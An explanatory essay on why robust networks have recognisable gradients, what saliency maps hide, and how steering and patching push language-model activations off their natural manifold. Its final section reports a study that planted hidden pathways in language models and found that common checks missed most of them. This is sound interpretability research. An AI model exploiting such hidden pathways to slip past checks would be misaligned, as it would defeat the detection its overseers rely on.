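Adversarial training raised the on-manifold fraction on the digits from 0.31 to 0.68, more than any of the refinements did. Its visible effect on gradients has been known since 2018, when *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, displayed the gradients of robust networks with only scaling and clipping. These gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Large steps along a robust network's gradient also made an image resemble a member of another class.

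Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this by what they call off-manifold robustness, meaning that the network responds less to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Let g be the gradient of the output and add a little random noise with variance σ² to every pixel. The average squared change in the output is about σ²‖g‖². If the noise is confined to off-manifold directions, it is σ²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the off-manifold part of g. The ratio

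‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

is therefore the share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the manifold, and also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies there.

So a network ignores off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity, even though the attacks it defends against can go in any direction, because the network needs its on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, whereas reducing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't if the data don't vary in those directions.

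They tested this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, including adversarial training, and gradually increased the strength of each.

| Strength of robust training | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Larger than on-manifold | About the same as without robust training | High | Noisy |
| Intermediate | Smaller than on-manifold | Still about the same | High | Most recognisable |
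| Excessive | Small | Falls | Falls steeply | Less recognisable |

The pattern was consistent across the methods and fits the argument well. However, "recognisable" here means similar, as judged by another network, to the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had already warned that claims about robust networks and human perception rested mostly on looking at pictures, and called for tests with people.

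A background can vary a lot and still be irrelevant to the class, so an ideal classifier's gradient would exclude it. The manifold of all natural images is therefore not quite the right reference either. Srinivas and colleagues added a letter A to MNIST images as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

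Newer work both confirms and uses this effect. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct its training data, and finds that more robust networks generally have more recognisable gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, on the grounds that an ordinary classifier can be accurate even if its gradients are arbitrary.

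### Uncovered features or a different network

The dimpled manifold model implies that adversarial training merely removes noise from the gradient, so a robust network's explanations reveal what the ordinary network had already learned. Two findings partly support this. Srinivas and colleagues found that off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed the same. Bordt and colleagues found that in ordinary training, the gradient quickly became more aligned with the digit manifold, then less aligned as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided the later decline.

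But on-manifold sensitivity can stay the same size while its direction changes, and an autoencoder may classify faint predictive patterns as off-manifold. Tsipras and colleagues give a simple case in which robust training produces a classifier that uses entirely different features. One clear feature, equal to 1 or −1, indicates the right class 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 faint features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A classifier that averages the faint features is right 99.9% of the time, but shifting each feature by 0.06 toward the other class reduces that to 0.1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses the clear feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

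The robust classifier's gradient is easy to read, but it highlights a feature that the more accurate classifier doesn't use. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on these data, because any classifier that is at least 99% accurate without an attack is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out what happens to the gradient in a similar case. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the best ordinary classifier uses u + 100z, where the measurement z varies a hundredth as much as u but separates the classes equally well. Its gradient is at 89 degrees to the line from the average dog to the average cat, so following it barely makes a dog more like a cat. In their analysis, robust training acts as if each variance v were

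v/2 + t + √(vt + v²/4),

where t grows with the strength of the attack. With t = 0.01, the score becomes about 0.98u + 0.90z. The gradient is now 42 degrees from the line between the averages, but accuracy has fallen from 92% to 84%, because z varies so little that a weight of 0.90 makes almost no use of it.

The gradient became more meaningful because the classifier stopped using a useful measurement. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as imposing a prior, or built-in preference, on what a network learns. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* calls it a human prior.

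For photographs, both processes probably occur. Robust networks usually lose accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests they have dropped more than artefacts, although sharper dimples could explain some of the loss. A robust network's gradient is therefore reasonable evidence about that network, but poor evidence about an ordinary one trained on the same data.

Even in a robust network, a recognisable gradient can have a large off-manifold part. The score of 0.68 on the digits means that the off-manifold part has a length of about 0.73, slightly longer than the on-manifold part. Salvatore and colleagues also conclude that highly robust networks remain far from human perception.

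### What a cleaned map can hide

The ordinary digit network's score of 0.31 means that the on-manifold part has about 10% of the gradient's squared length. When the input moves a small step along the gradient, the on-manifold part also accounts for about 10% of the change in the output, so a map of only that part would leave out the other 90%.

Bordt and colleagues accept this, holding that directions unrelated to the data are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". For ordinary networks, this position conflicts with Ilyas and colleagues' objection that natural-looking explanations hide predictive patterns. A saliency map without those patterns could leave a user believing that the network relies on the same features of an image as a person does.

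For a photograph of a retina, Bordt and colleagues describe the raw gradient as wrongly focused on the pupil, and prefer a method that highlights other areas. But if the network does use the pupil region, perhaps because of some quirk in how clinics took the photographs, the raw gradient would be correct and the more sensible-looking map would hide a serious fault in the network. Comparing the maps with what a doctor would look at can't settle which one is correct. A better test would be to alter the pupil region and see whether the diagnosis changes.

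Some interpretability researchers are more pessimistic. They think attacks mostly exploit real features and only occasionally exploit bugs, because networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images and Nakkiran needed a specially designed attack to prevent it. This would be a problem for any approach that relies on human intuition, since people might never develop an intuitive understanding of a network that bases its decisions on patterns they can't see. Researchers would then need to put more work into training networks that are robust and interpretable from the start.

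The argument that predictive, unrecognisable features exist is strong. The claim that they dominate depends on the size of the attack, since the smallest changes that Crawford and colleagues tested mostly exploited weaknesses of a single network. Researchers can study even an unintuitive pattern by measuring how well it predicts the class, which networks share it and what happens when they remove it.

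### Explaining ordinary decisions and predicting failures

Much of the disagreement disappears once the explanation's purpose is clear. A tool for explaining decisions on natural images can drop the directions in which those images don't vary. In the loan example, the same approach keeps the weight on gender and drops the 1,000-fold term.

The tool still has to keep the directions in which images vary only slightly but in a way that depends on the class. An autoencoder with a short code doesn't identify these directions reliably. One check is to run the network on the autoencoder's reconstructions. If the network's predictions change, the lost detail may matter, although blur introduced by the autoencoder could also cause the change. If the predictions stay the same, removing the detail from the explanation is easier to justify.

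Predicting how the network will fail under attack requires the whole gradient. The off-manifold part is usually the most useful because it points towards the nearest errors, as Shamir and colleagues showed with their attacks. Even the whole gradient describes the network only near the image, so an attacker who moves farther has to recompute it.

A tool could serve both purposes by showing the two parts separately, with their lengths. Users would then see when a clear picture accounts for only a small part of the network's response.

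### Leaving the manifold inside a language model

Researchers who study language models have the same problem with activations instead of pixels. In activation patching, they replace some of a model's activations with those from another input and check whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a vector to the activations. Both methods can put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions, adding a random steering vector almost certainly produces such a state, and extends the result to vectors extracted from a model's own activations.

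In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were about 77 times as long as a typical natural change in activations for a Qwen model and 26 times for a Llama model. Vectors scaled down to the size of a natural change had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task, rescaled to match the intended vector's length, worked slightly better than the intended one. Successful steering with such long vectors is therefore weak evidence that their direction represents the task.

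Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an intervention can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In their example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "A" if any of the units is active. The third unit computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is zero for every natural input of either class. One natural input of class B has the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). To turn it into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and gets (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now has a value of 0.5 and the other two are silent. The answer changes to "A", but only through a unit that no natural A activates.

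Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention move activations away from their natural distribution. They don't think this is always harmful. The unnatural part may not affect later layers, and the shift matters only if it undermines the researcher's claim.

Staying close to natural activations seems to help control a model. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering in a straight line gave outputs far from the intended ones, while steering along the curve where natural activations lie kept them closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances along such a curved surface match differences in the model's behaviour.

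Distance from the manifold is a bad test of whether an intervention used the model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. The pathways were inactive on the test prompts. In one task, the models chose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Two standard distance measures ranked interventions that worked through a planted pathway as further from natural activations than those that used the normal mechanism only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A small change to the activations can trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism may need a larger one.

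A better test was to force later units back into their natural ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same. This identified the wrong-mechanism cases well when the pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but it was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on units outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also excluded the main directions that carry the answer and searched for another direction that would still change it. On a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from this search depended on units outside their natural range. The low rate for standard interventions is only partly reassuring, because the same check missed at least 97% of the planted cases in which every unit stayed within its range.
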